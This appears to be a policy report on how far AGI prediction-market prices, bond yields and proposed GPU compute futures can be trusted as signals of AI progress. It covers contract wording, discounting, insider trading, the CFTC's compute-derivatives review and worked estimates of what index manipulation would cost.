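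Even the more popular AI contracts can have very imprecise prices. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had a volume of $319,365 and displayed a 7% chance of a valuation between $2.00 and $2.25 trillion. That 7% was the midpoint between two prices. Buying "yes" cost 11.1 cents, and buying "no" cost 96.8 cents, which is equivalent to selling "yes" at 3.2. The midpoint would have triggered a rule that starts a review at 5%, but the selling price would not have.

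### What a company has to say

Kalshi and Polymarket each have a contract that depends on a company announcing AGI, and neither contract requires anyone to check the claim. Kalshi's contract covers any company and requires an official announcement, which "must explicitly state that the company has achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Calling a system "AGI-like" or "AGI-level" doesn't count. Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI or its representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)", and the main source for deciding this is information from OpenAI.

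These prices therefore reflect what traders expect companies to say. If a company built a system that most experts would call AGI but described it as "AGI-level", the Kalshi contract would pay nothing. If a company announced AGI to impress investors, the contract would pay $1 even if most experts disagreed.

In early 2025, traders seem to have thought it quite likely that OpenAI would announce AGI without having achieved it. Traders on Manifold put the chance of AGI arriving that year at 14%, while those on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing it at 24% and 27%. The comparison is rough because the exchanges attract different people, but if companies only announce what they have achieved, an announcement by one company should be less likely than AGI arriving anywhere.

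The difference between the two Kalshi series in 2026 also depends on what companies choose to say. In April, traders gave OpenAI a 44% chance of announcing AGI before 2030. In June, they gave a 71% chance that at least one company would. Some of the gap may be a change of opinion. The rest means that traders expected other companies to make the claim, perhaps because dozens of firms could do so and only one has to. A regulator who used the any-company series to measure danger would be relying on every company not to announce AGI carelessly.

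### Why a four-year price isn't a probability

Suppose a contract has a 90% chance of paying $1 in four years, and a savings account pays 4% interest. In that time, 77 cents in the account would grow to 90 cents, which is the contract's expected payout. An investor who cares about the expected return therefore won't pay more than 77 cents for the contract, even though its chance of paying is 90%.

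The same problem also discourages traders from correcting prices that are too high. Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and has a true chance of 2%. Someone who sells it puts up 90 cents and can expect to have 98 cents after four years, a return of about 2.15% a year. Even though the price is five times too high, the seller would earn more in the savings account.

For a contract with true chance *q* that settles after *T* years, when money can earn an interest rate *r* elsewhere, neither buyers nor sellers can beat the savings account if the price is between

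*q*/(1 + *r*)^*T* and 1 − (1 − *q*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*.

The table shows this range at 4% interest.

| Years to settlement | True chance 2% | True chance 90% | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 5.8 cents | 86.5 to 90.4 cents | 3.8 cents |
| 2 | 1.8 to 9.4 cents | 83.2 to 90.8 cents | 7.5 cents |
| 4 | 1.7 to 16.2 cents | 76.9 to 91.5 cents | 14.5 cents |
| 10 | 1.4 to 33.8 cents | 60.8 to 93.2 cents | 32.4 cents |

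Ignoring risk and fees, the width of the range in which nobody has a good reason to correct a price depends only on the interest rate and the time to settlement. For a four-year contract, the range is about 14 cents wide. The true range is wider because trading is risky and may involve fees. A manipulator could use this range to push a contract with a 2% chance from 2 cents to 15, a large distortion that a rational investor might leave alone for years.

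An exchange can narrow the range by paying interest on open positions. If it pays 3.25% while the savings account pays 4%, the four-year range shrinks from 14.5 cents to about 3 cents. Polymarket pays interest on selected long-dated contracts, and Kalshi has paid a variable rate on open positions since late 2024. Manifold's play money can't earn interest in a bank, but a trader who locks it up for ten years can't use it on questions that settle next week.

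AGI contracts pay "yes" holders soon after an announcement but pay "no" holders only at the deadline. People who bet against an announcement therefore bear most of the cost of waiting. If positions earn no interest, this tends to make the price of "yes" too high.

Kalshi's prices still look odd at long range. Contracts on a company announcing AGI before 2029, 2030 and 2031 trade at 64, 71 and 73 cents. Taken literally, these prices imply that if no company has announced AGI before 2029, there is a 19% chance that one will during 2029. If none has by the end of that year, the chance for 2030 falls to 7%. Traders might think that companies would have stopped using the term "AGI" by then, or hardly anyone may bother to correct the price of the longest contract.

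### When a dollar loses its value

A contract that pays out on human extinction is worth nothing to its buyer, however likely extinction is, because nobody could collect if it happened and the contract pays nothing if it doesn't. Anyone can sell such contracts at a cent each and expect to keep the money, so a price near zero would not show that extinction is unlikely.

Less extreme outcomes cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI transforms the economy, which has a 20% chance of happening and would make everyone ten times richer. If the traders have logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is then worth only a tenth as much to them. The price at which they are willing to trade is

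(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.024,

or 2.4 cents for an event with a 20% chance. If AI instead took people's jobs and left everyone with half their wealth, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them. They would buy the contract as insurance, and the same calculation gives 33 cents. Without knowing whether traders expect AI to make them richer or poorer, an observer can't tell from the price whether it is too high or too low.

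A trader may be able to avoid the problem by selling early. If evidence of a transformation builds up over a year, the price should rise while money still works normally, and the trader can sell and spend the profit. But this requires a buyer who still wants the contract, and that buyer faces the same problem with less time left.

The difficulty is fairly small for contracts on AGI announcements, because a company could announce AGI without changing how much Kalshi's payout would buy. It is much more serious for contracts on disasters and economic upheaval, the contracts a safety regulator would most want to use.

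### Who decides whether the contract pays

An AI developer can push many of the contracts about it toward either outcome, because it chooses when to release a model, what to name it and whether to call it AGI. A company as large as OpenAI has little reason to do this to win a bet when the whole AGI contract has $9,139 of liquidity. A rule that suspended training after an AGI announcement, or when the price of a contract on such an announcement rose, would give it a much stronger reason to avoid calling a model AGI.

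Companies can have other reasons to time an announcement. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft in early 2025, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies had agreed on a definition of AGI based on the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Billions of dollars could therefore depend on whether OpenAI declared AGI, so a declaration would be a poor measure of what its models could do.

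Contracts on the "best" AI model depend on someone's ranking. Kalshi's weekly contracts use Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Asterisk objects that AI experts don't consider these votes a credible measure. Developers can also tailor a model to them. In April 2025, Meta gave Arena a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The public version later ranked far lower, so any bet on that week's ranking depended partly on which version Meta submitted.

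US regulators have started to worry about contracts like these. In March 2026, the CFTC drew attention to contracts that settle on the action of one person or a small group, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. On September 22 it went further in Staff Letter No. 26-27, on what traders call mention markets, which pay out according to whether someone says certain words, attends an event or interacts with another person (*CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts*, 2026).

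*CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'* (Randall, 2026) reports that the CFTC's staff now presume mention-market contracts are open to manipulation unless the exchange can show otherwise. Their letter doesn't ban these contracts or create new legal duties. The staff contrast them with contracts on interest-rate decisions, elections and sports scores, which no single person controls.

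Because the letter is about individuals, it doesn't obviously apply to a company's announcement, but the staff's four questions fit Kalshi's AGI contract well. The contract pays only if a company uses particular words, and a chief executive could decide alone to use them.

| What CFTC staff will ask | How an AGI announcement would fare |
|---|---|
| Do legal, professional or fiduciary duties deter the person from manipulating the outcome? | Partly. Executives who mislead investors risk lawsuits, but a false claim is hard to prove when AGI has no agreed meaning |
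| Could someone else put pressure on that person? | Yes. Investors, business partners and governments may all want to encourage or prevent an announcement |
| Can outsiders verify the conduct, and does the public watch it closely? | They can easily verify what the company said, but not whether it was true |
| Has the exchange designed its surveillance and position limits for this contract? | It would have to identify employees, contractors and investors who know the company's plans |

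The case that seems to have prompted the letter involved a contract on whether former congressman George Santos would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. The CFTC found that Santos had traded the contract while posting misleading statements on social media to move its price. He agreed in July to return $17,569.98 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and stay off CFTC-registered exchanges for three years. It was the agency's first enforcement action for manipulating a prediction market. An AI executive could manipulate a market the same way by hinting at a release date, and many people already post such hints without betting on them.

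### Bets by people inside AI companies

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI didn't disclose the employee's name or trades, according to the report as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Nobody outside the company can therefore check how the bets affected prices.

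There may have been many more such bets. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* cites an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. Unusual Whales considered factors including account age, trading history and bet size. A new user who bet heavily on a hunch could fit the same pattern, so the analysis doesn't prove that these positions were insider trades.

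In the largest case to reach court, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with using confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). The bets were on search trends, not AI timelines. In September, the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, 2026, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*).

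Insider trading is unfair to the people on the other side of the trade, but it can make a price more accurate. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted insiders on the grounds that their bets add a "signal". Whether a price can be trusted depends heavily on what the insider does besides buying.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a lab releases its next model by December 31, and it trades at 40 cents. An engineer who knows that the launch is set for December 15 buys until the price reaches 80 cents. This makes the price more accurate, although the engineer has probably broken company rules and perhaps the law. A colleague who instead bought at 40 cents and spread a false rumour of an early launch to sell at 80 would be manipulating the market and making the price less accurate.

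The lab's head of product could buy contracts at 40 cents and then bring forward a launch planned for January 10 so that they pay out. The higher price would turn out to be correct, but it would have risen because of a bet, and the lab would have had less time to test the model. A price can therefore be accurate even when the lab is doing exactly what a safety rule is meant to prevent.

An OpenAI employee may know for certain whether a model will be released next week, but nobody there knows whether the company will announce AGI in 2029. Insider trading should therefore improve the accuracy of prices most for contracts that are about to settle, when a regulator has little time left to act. For release dates, a regulator could require developers to report their plans rather than infer them from a price.

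Market makers who fear insiders offer worse prices, even when no insider is trading. Outsiders with useful opinions about AI may then decide not to trade, in which case prices won't reflect what they know.

### Interest rates and share prices

Government bond markets are so large that no AI developer could realistically keep their prices from moving. Investors trade roughly $1 trillion of US government debt a day. In a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish therefore proposed inferring AI timelines from long-term interest rates. They developed the idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

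Their argument starts from the reasons people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to put money aside now. So does someone who expects to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest to attract savings. In a standard model with steady growth, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *θg*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption and *θ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Both very good and very bad AI should raise *r*.

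Expectations about AI can move interest rates enough to notice. Suppose ten-year bonds would pay a real 2% if nobody expected anything unusual from AI. If investors then see a 10% chance of extinction within that time, a dollar at the end is worth 90% as much to them on average, and the rate has to rise to about 3.1%. If they instead see a 10% chance of becoming ten times richer than they otherwise would be, the dollar is worth 91% as much on average under logarithmic utility, and the rate rises to about 3.0%. A regulator couldn't tell from the rate which outcome investors expected might happen, although a risk of extinction calls for stopping AI development and a chance of great wealth might call for speeding it up.

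Chow and colleagues also found that, across countries, higher growth forecasts went with higher long-term real interest rates. In the 2023 essay, they argued that rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI of either kind within 30 years. They concluded that either timelines were long or investors were making an enormous mistake, and that in the second case anyone who expected transformative AI sooner could profit.

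The profit from betting on higher rates is uncertain because it depends on other investors changing their minds, which could take years. Someone betting on extinction gains nothing if other investors don't change their minds before it happens. This is the same payoff problem in a much bigger market. Low rates may therefore mean that most investors haven't thought about transformative AI, and that the few who have can't make enough money to change the price.

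Interest rates also move for many other reasons. Between January 2022 and October 2023, the real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by more than three percentage points, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. By the arithmetic above, a three-point rise would correspond to a 25% chance of extinction within ten years. ChatGPT came out during that period, so someone could easily have misread the rise as a signal about AI. Ordinary AI investment can also raise rates, because companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings.

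Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to get around this by looking at short periods. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), they examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release made investors expect transformative AI sooner, Chow and colleagues' argument implies that long-term yields should rise. Instead, they fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. Yields fell on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds, mainly long-term ones.

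Using a simple economic model, Andrews and Farboodi interpret the falls as a sign that investors lowered their expectations of growth or came to think extreme outcomes, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, less likely. They found little evidence that greater uncertainty about growth caused the falls. Taken at face value, these results mean that the releases made investors think a transformation less likely.

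There are at least two other explanations. Investors usually know that a model is coming, so yields should respond only to how the model compares with what they expected. If investors expected a breakthrough and got a modest improvement, yields would fall even if those investors took transformative AI very seriously. Other news can also easily obscure the effect in a sample with only two years of releases. GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when investors were rushing to buy government bonds. Yields that stay low for weeks are also harder to attribute to a release than a change in the first hour, because more has happened by then.

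The model may also be wrong about saving because it represents the whole population as one typical person. If AI mostly enriches shareholders, workers who fear for their jobs might save more, which would lower interest rates even as a transformation approached.

Share prices are no easier to interpret. Faster growth should raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and extinction would end those profits. Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates partly for this reason. The share prices of AI companies also depend on who earns the profits from AI, and a company can become extremely valuable by selling AI that is well short of AGI. If a regulator treated Anthropic's valuation as a measure of danger, a successful new subscription plan could trigger the policy.

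### How settled AI contracts have done

OpenAI didn't announce AGI in 2025, so people who had bought "yes" for 24 cents on Kalshi or 27 on Polymarket early that year lost their money. As with Trump's win in 2024, one result is very weak evidence about whether the price was fair. A useful track record would need many contracts on unrelated events, but the exchanges list only a few AGI contracts a year, and most depend on the same handful of companies.

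Contracts on model releases settle more often. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* (Miller, 2026) reports that Polymarket's contract on OpenAI releasing GPT-5.5 by June 30, 2026 traded at around 95 cents before the release on April 23. That was a good forecast but not a very difficult one, because the deadline was still more than two months away. It also measured OpenAI's schedule rather than the model's capabilities, since OpenAI could have given the same name to a weaker model or released the same model under another name.

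In Asterisk's comparison of 5,703 settled Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on potentially useful subjects, higher volume went with greater accuracy among contracts that ran for at least 90 days, but there was no significant relationship for shorter ones. This evidence is indirect, but the AGI contracts run for a year or more, so their low volume is a reason to trust them less, although $78,000 is above the recent median of $42,000 for contracts in this group. Accuracy in the group improved until early 2025 and has not improved since.

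AI progress in 2026 has been so fast that even a well-traded forecast is hard to judge. A price from April could have been reasonable given what people knew then and still look far too low by October. The AGI contracts can't show whether a forecast of progress was right, because they don't measure what AI became able to do. If OpenAI makes no AGI announcement by December 31, 2026, Polymarket traders who bet against one will collect the same dollar per share whether they expected slow progress or expected rapid progress that OpenAI would be cautious about announcing.

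## Can compute prices be trusted as a signal about AI?

The price of renting an AI chip might seem a more solid guide to AI progress than the AGI contracts, because it depends on what people will pay to use the chip rather than on what companies announce. Several exchanges want to list futures on that price, which would show what traders are willing to pay for compute up to three years ahead.

### The contracts and their delayed launch

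CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, plans separate futures contracts on the cost of renting two Nvidia AI chips: the H100, a widely used chip introduced in 2022, and its more powerful successor, the B200. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or about a month's use of one chip, according to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). CME would list a contract for each of the next 36 months. When a contract expires, the two sides settle the difference in cash, and each one-cent change in the hourly price changes the payout by $7.30. At a hypothetical price of $3.00 an hour, which most of the examples below also use, one contract covers $2,190 of rent.

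The settlement price comes from an index, an average of rental prices that an outside firm compiles. CME uses Silicon Data, and its rival Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) has a similar plan with Ornn. *The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) describes major exchanges pairing up with new index firms. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports that Nodal Exchange and the index firm Compute Desk announced a competing contract on September 3, 2026.

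CME wanted to start trading on October 5, but the CFTC extended its review to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues" and its unfinished consultation on compute derivatives (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026). No decision appears to have followed. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, as saved on November 15, still described the contracts as pending regulatory review, and searches in early December found no announcement of a CFTC decision.

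In August, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review because Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). In late October he still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). His complaint about unequal treatment is reasonable, but the CFTC could also address it by examining Kalshi's product more closely.

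### How the indexes are built

Silicon Data publishes daily rental prices for several kinds of AI chip. According to Yang, in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, it collects prices from cloud companies (including very large ones such as Amazon and Microsoft), data centres that house other companies' machines, and private rental markets. It then converts them into a standard hourly rate. Some conversion is necessary because an H100 is worth more in a well-connected cluster than in a badly connected one, but it makes the index depend partly on the firm's judgement.

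The indexes behind CME's contracts are narrower. They cover on-demand rates, which customers pay when they make no long commitment. They include only "neoclouds", smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, and exclude the hyperscalers.

On-demand rates respond quickly to a shortage, which is useful in a signal. But they can move a lot while most customers pay the same. Suppose customers rent 95% of all H100s on fixed contracts at $2.00 an hour and 5% on demand at $3.00. The average cost of an H100-hour is $2.05. If the on-demand rate doubles to $6.00, the index doubles too, but the average cost rises by only 7%, to $2.20.

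An index firm can use the rates providers advertise or the prices in completed deals. Anyone can check an advertised rate, but the provider can change it at any time, and perhaps nobody is paying it. Completed deals show what somebody paid, but outsiders usually can't see them, and there may be too few to give a steady average. Whether ICE's contract would be harder to manipulate than CME's therefore depends on how much of each index comes from completed deals and how many independent companies made them.

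Differences between chips also make compute prices less reliable. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* explains that the plan CME and Silicon Data announced in May used a standard unit, one hour of an H100 at a given numerical precision, and converted other chips into it with preset coefficients. These coefficients go out of date when better software changes the chips' relative speeds. CME's August contracts largely avoid this problem by using separate indexes for the H100 and the B200, but that splits trading between two contracts.

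Silicon Data, which calculates the index, is "backed by global trading firm DRW" (CME Group, 2026). The CFTC accused DRW, unsuccessfully, of manipulating the settlement price of an interest-rate contract. DRW's backing isn't evidence that it influences the index, but if DRW also trades the futures, other traders will want proof that it can't see the index early or influence how Silicon Data calculates it.

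### What worries the CFTC

In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), published on August 21, the CFTC asks what an exchange should have to show before it lists such a contract. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* that the request doesn't propose new rules.

The CFTC's preliminary view is that buyers and sellers set most compute prices in private two-party deals. It understands that these deals account for most of the market's economic value, but the parties tend not to disclose them. Prices can vary greatly with provider, region and contract terms. The agency also thinks that dominant companies may have enough pricing power to make manipulation possible, and that compute may not yet be standardised or liquid enough to support a normal futures market.

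These doubts matter legally because US exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. Under the CFTC's guidance, a cash-settled contract passes this test only if its settlement price is reliable, commercially acceptable, public and timely, and comes from a liquid market that is hard to manipulate. The CFTC asks whether any existing compute price qualifies, and what it should do if none does.

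Its most specific question concerns the companies that own the chips. Some published compute prices, it notes, come wholly or partly from rates that providers post themselves, and the remaining data come from trading venues that a few participants run or dominate. The CFTC asks what would stop a provider from moving an index by

- changing its posted rate
- sending capacity to a venue that the index counts, or keeping it away from one
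- making or refusing deals during the period when the index firm collects prices.

The agency then asks whether futures would make the problem worse. A provider with no futures position posts rates to attract customers, but once money depends on the index, it may also have a reason to change the rates it posts, what it discloses and which deals it makes in private. Some traders can influence the settlement price in most futures markets, but here the companies that sell compute may also supply the prices used in the index.

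Surveillance would also be difficult, because large-trader reports show who holds futures but not why a neocloud raised its rates on the last day of the month. The CFTC therefore asks whether to require exchanges to have information-sharing agreements with every venue and provider whose prices enter an index. It also asks whether to allow a contract to settle on data that the agency may be unable to observe or verify.

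In the same document, the CFTC also makes a case for compute futures. The White House's AI Action Plan recommends improving the financial market for compute so that startups and academics can get access to compute. The CFTC also quotes the economist Federico Bandi's view that futures would let markets "aggregate and reveal information about the future of the AI economy". So far the CFTC has only raised the worries as questions, and it hasn't reported any manipulation of a compute index.

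### Replies from exchanges, index firms and critics

The CFTC received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Ornn asked the agency to apply existing law in a "principles-based manner" that lets well-designed contracts develop and keeps the usual protections against manipulation (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*). Existing law already rules out contracts that are easy to manipulate, so a lot depends on what evidence the CFTC would accept that an index is sound.

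The Hyperliquid Policy Center supported futures on GPU rents and on the price of tokens, the units of text that AI models read and write. The center shares its name with a cryptocurrency exchange known for futures that never expire. EconoTimes reports that the center wants market surveillance, limits on positions and borrowing, and public rules for how each index works. It would also let different contracts use different indexes if each index meets a reliability standard.

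Allowing several indexes would let an analyst compare them and investigate when they diverge. But it also lets a manipulator pick the weakest one, and it spreads trading over more contracts, so each is less liquid. Contracts that never expire have no final settlement to manipulate, but regular payments between buyers and sellers keep their prices close to an index, which gives a manipulator a reason to push that index repeatedly.

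Ornn, Hyperliquid and DRW would all expect to gain from a bigger market. DRW's founder, Don Wilson, argues that tools for managing compute risk would make AI cheaper to finance. *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026) reports his argument, along with CFTC chairman Michael Selig's enthusiasm for a "gold standard" market in compute. Wilson has also said that hyperscalers "benefit from opaque pricing", according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. As an index investor, he has an interest in more transparent prices, but his point is still a good one. Semafor calls compute an oligopoly that suits the oligopolists, and the indexes need price data from companies that may prefer to keep it secret.

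Outside the consultation, Gupta argues in *AI compute has a governance problem* that exchanges have moved faster than the governance these products need. Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy* warns that if the futures work badly, they could connect a heavily indebted AI industry more closely to the rest of the financial system. The more ordinary risk is that a contract protects a company poorly because its index doesn't follow the price of the capacity the company uses, as Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* explains.

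### What a 10-cent push would cost

A trader who has bought 10,000 of CME's contracts has a position covering 7.3 million GPU-hours, worth $21.9 million at $3.00 per hour. The trader gains $73,000 for every cent the settlement price rises, or $730,000 if the index settles at $3.10 instead of $3.00. Nobody outside Silicon Data can calculate exactly what it would cost to move its index, but some simple assumptions allow a rough estimate.

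If one provider has a quarter of the weight in an index of posted rates, it can raise the index by 10 cents an hour by raising its own rate by 40 cents. If that provider rents out 2,000 H100s on demand and a quarter of its customers leave, in one day it would lose $36,000 in rent from the 500 idle chips and collect an extra $14,400 from the other 1,500, for a net loss of $21,600. If it has no chips to spare, raising the posted rate might cost nothing, because it can advertise any price for chips that nobody can rent.

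To move an index of completed deals, a trader has to pay for real rentals. Suppose the index averages the price of 500,000 GPU-hours a day, equal to about 21,000 chips running around the clock, and the market price is $3.00 an hour. A trader who rented 5% of those hours at $5.00 would raise the average by 10 cents and overpay by $50,000 (25,000 hours × $2.00). If the index firm excluded any price above $3.60, the trader would have to rent a sixth of the hours at $3.60 to get the same increase, and would again overpay by $50,000.

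The two figures match because the overpayment always equals the rise in the index multiplied by all the hours in the index. With a rise of *d* dollars, a futures position covering *F* GPU-hours and an index covering *V* GPU-hours, the trader's profit is

*d* × (*F* − *V*).

Pushing up the index is profitable when the trader's futures position covers more hours than the index does. This is a simple version of Kumar and Seppi's scheme, in which a trader overpays in one market to gain more in another. Here the futures cover 7.3 million hours and the index covers 500,000, so a one-day push is very profitable. If the contract settled on a month's average, the index would cover 15.2 million hours and the trader would lose money.

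A provider could also move the index by changing which deals it counts, without changing any prices. For example, an index of 100 equal-sized deals, 60 at $2.60 an hour and 40 at $3.60, averages $3.00. If the provider moves 20 of the cheaper deals to private contracts that the index doesn't cover, the average of the remaining 80 is $3.10, even though no customer pays more.

| Way to raise the index from $3.00 to $3.10 | Cost if one day's index decides settlement | Cost if a month's average decides it |
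|---|---|---|
| A provider with a quarter of the weight raises its posted rate by 40 cents | $21,600 | $657,000 |
| A trader overpays in completed deals | $50,000 | $1.52 million |
| A provider moves 20 cheap deals out of the index | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |

Against these costs, the trader would gain $730,000, less about $68,500 in exchange fees if it isn't a CME member. The gain could easily be smaller, because buying 10,000 contracts in a new market with few sellers would push up their price. If the trader paid an average of 5 cents too much, half the gain would disappear. A trader with no use for the rented hours would also lose whatever it couldn't recover by subletting them. In the one-day example with 5% of the hours, the whole rental bill is $125,000, so the push would still be profitable.

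Other assumptions could make it cheaper to push up the index. If the trader rents from a friendly company at an inflated price, the company can return the overpayment later, leaving the risk of getting caught as the only real deterrent. Rivals may also respond to a higher posted rate by raising their own, which would move the index further.

Data-centre owners who hedge will usually have the opposite incentive, because they sell futures. An owner who has sold 10,000 contracts gains $730,000 if the index settles 10 cents lower. A provider with a quarter of the index's weight could lower it by that much by cutting its posted rate by 40 cents for a day, which would cost $19,200 on its 2,000 chips. Such a cut would look like ordinary competition, which would often be the real reason for it.

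Once policy depends on the price, someone can gain from manipulating the price without holding any futures. One of the invented triggers from the start of the report would require tighter security for model weights when a GPU-hour falls below $1. If the rule used the index of completed deals described above and the index stood at 95 cents, an AI developer could lift it to $1.05 by overpaying by $50,000 a day, which might cost much less than the extra security.

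### Why next year's price can drift away from today's

Even without manipulation, the futures price of compute is less closely tied to the current rental price than most commodity futures are to their spot prices. Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (July 2026) attributes this to the fact that compute can't be stored, so a GPU-hour that goes unused today is lost.

With a storable commodity such as gold, the one-year futures price can't go far above

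current price × (1 + interest rate) + storage cost.

If gold costs $4,000, annual interest is 4% and a year's storage costs $10, the upper limit on the one-year futures price is $4,170. If the futures price reaches $4,300, a trader can borrow $4,000, buy gold, sell a futures contract and deliver the gold a year later for a certain profit of $130. Traders do this until the gap closes. They don't need an opinion about next year's gold price, so even a large distortion attracts traders who will correct it.

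Nobody can buy an H100-hour today and store it to deliver next year. If the current rate is $3.00, next year's futures could trade at $2.00 or $5.00, and anyone who thought the price was wrong would have to bet on the future rental rate and might lose. That risk makes traders less able to correct a wrong price. Analysts also can't check an odd futures price against the current rate.

Customers can partly make up for this by waiting. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) notes that some AI work has a deadline but no fixed start time, so "demand can wait while capacity cannot." If rents are high on Monday, a company can wait until Thursday to run a large batch of documents through its model, which brings the two days' prices closer together. Waiting does much less to connect this year's price with next year's.

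Although traders can't store compute hours, they can buy chips, and this sets a rough upper limit on prices over several years. If an H100 with its share of the server costs $35,000 and takes 80 cents an hour to run, an owner who rents it out for every hour of 36 months (26,280 hours) breaks even at an average of about $2.13 an hour, ignoring interest and resale value. If futures for the whole three years averaged $3.00, companies could sell them, buy more chips and lock in a profit. The new supply would eventually bring rents down.

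That limit is weak because it applies only to the three-year average and data centres take a long time to build, so the price in any single month can be far above it. Below $2.13, owners can't undo their spending on chips, so they keep renting them out as long as rents cover the running cost. The average could therefore be anywhere from 80 cents to $2.13 without causing anyone to build more capacity or switch off existing chips.

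Electricity is the closest comparison because it is hard to store in large amounts, and Bandi draws on research about it. In a 2002 model by Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon, the futures price of power tends to be below the expected later price when demand is low and fairly steady. It rises relative to that expected price when demand is high or volatile, because buyers want protection against price spikes. If compute works the same way, futures prices will look most alarming when AI companies most fear a shortage, even if their best guess about rents hasn't changed. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), which proposes futures on the price of AI tokens, also uses electricity's price spikes as a model.

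Silicon Data already publishes estimates of forward compute prices for the H100, the B200 and the older A100 up to 36 months ahead, according to Yang. Until compute futures trade on an exchange, a regulator has no comparable public price to check these estimates against.

### One price, opposite stories

Even if these problems went away and the rental price were perfectly fair, it would still measure what an hour on a particular chip is worth. In a passage the CFTC quotes, Bandi places that price between the infrastructure that supplies compute and the models that use it. The price reflects both the cost of chips and energy and the value of training and running AI, so a change in it doesn't show whether AI is speeding up.

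| Change in H100 rents | If AI progress is speeding up | If AI progress is slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | New models are so useful that developers compete for chips | A chip shortage or a lack of electricity leaves developers with less compute |
| Fall | Newer chips arrive in large numbers, so developers have more compute overall | Customers lose interest and developers cut back |

A fall in rents is especially easy to misread when the chip is ageing. Say a B200 does 2.5 times as much work per hour as an H100 and rents for $5.00 an hour. A customer who could use either won't pay more than $2.00 for the H100. If new factories bring the B200 down to $4.00, that customer won't pay more than $1.60 for the H100. H100 rents could therefore fall by 20% because developers have more compute than ever, while a regulator watching only the H100 might conclude that the boom was ending. Comparing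 the two contracts would help, since a loss of interest in AI should also leave B200s idle, but prices alone don't show how many chips are idle.

A change in compute prices caused by energy costs can be mistaken for a change in demand. If an H100 and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about 11 cents an hour. Doubling the price of electricity adds another 11 cents, slightly more than the 10-cent push above. The extra cost may not reach customers straight away, but it discourages new data centres, which tends to raise rents later.

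Export rules can move compute prices in different directions in different places. If the United States blocked a shipment of chips to another country, chip rental prices there would probably rise, while the chips kept at home might lower US rental prices. An index of US neocloud prices would then make compute look more plentiful, even though developers abroad had less of it.

Better algorithms make compute prices even harder to interpret. If researchers learn to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, developers could rent fewer chips, which would lower rents, or find so many new uses for the cheaper models that they rent more, which would raise rents. A safety regulator would want to know about the discovery in either case.

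Prices for AI tokens are closer to what customers buy, but they may reflect business strategy more than AI ability. The head of a large data-centre operator told Semafor that AI companies are "massively, massively underpricing" tokens. If that is right, token prices could rise simply because investors had stopped subsidising them.

It is unclear whether a safety regulator should worry more about high or low compute prices. Cheap compute lets more people train or run a dangerous model, while expensive compute may be a sign that the leading developers are racing. A trigger based on high rents would also have the feedback problem described earlier. If high rents led to a pause on the largest training runs, the chips reserved for those runs would become available to everyone else, and rents would fall back below the trigger.

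### Counting chips and operations

Many of these ambiguities disappear if the regulator also knows how much compute people are using.

| Rents | Chips in use | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Demand grew faster than supply |
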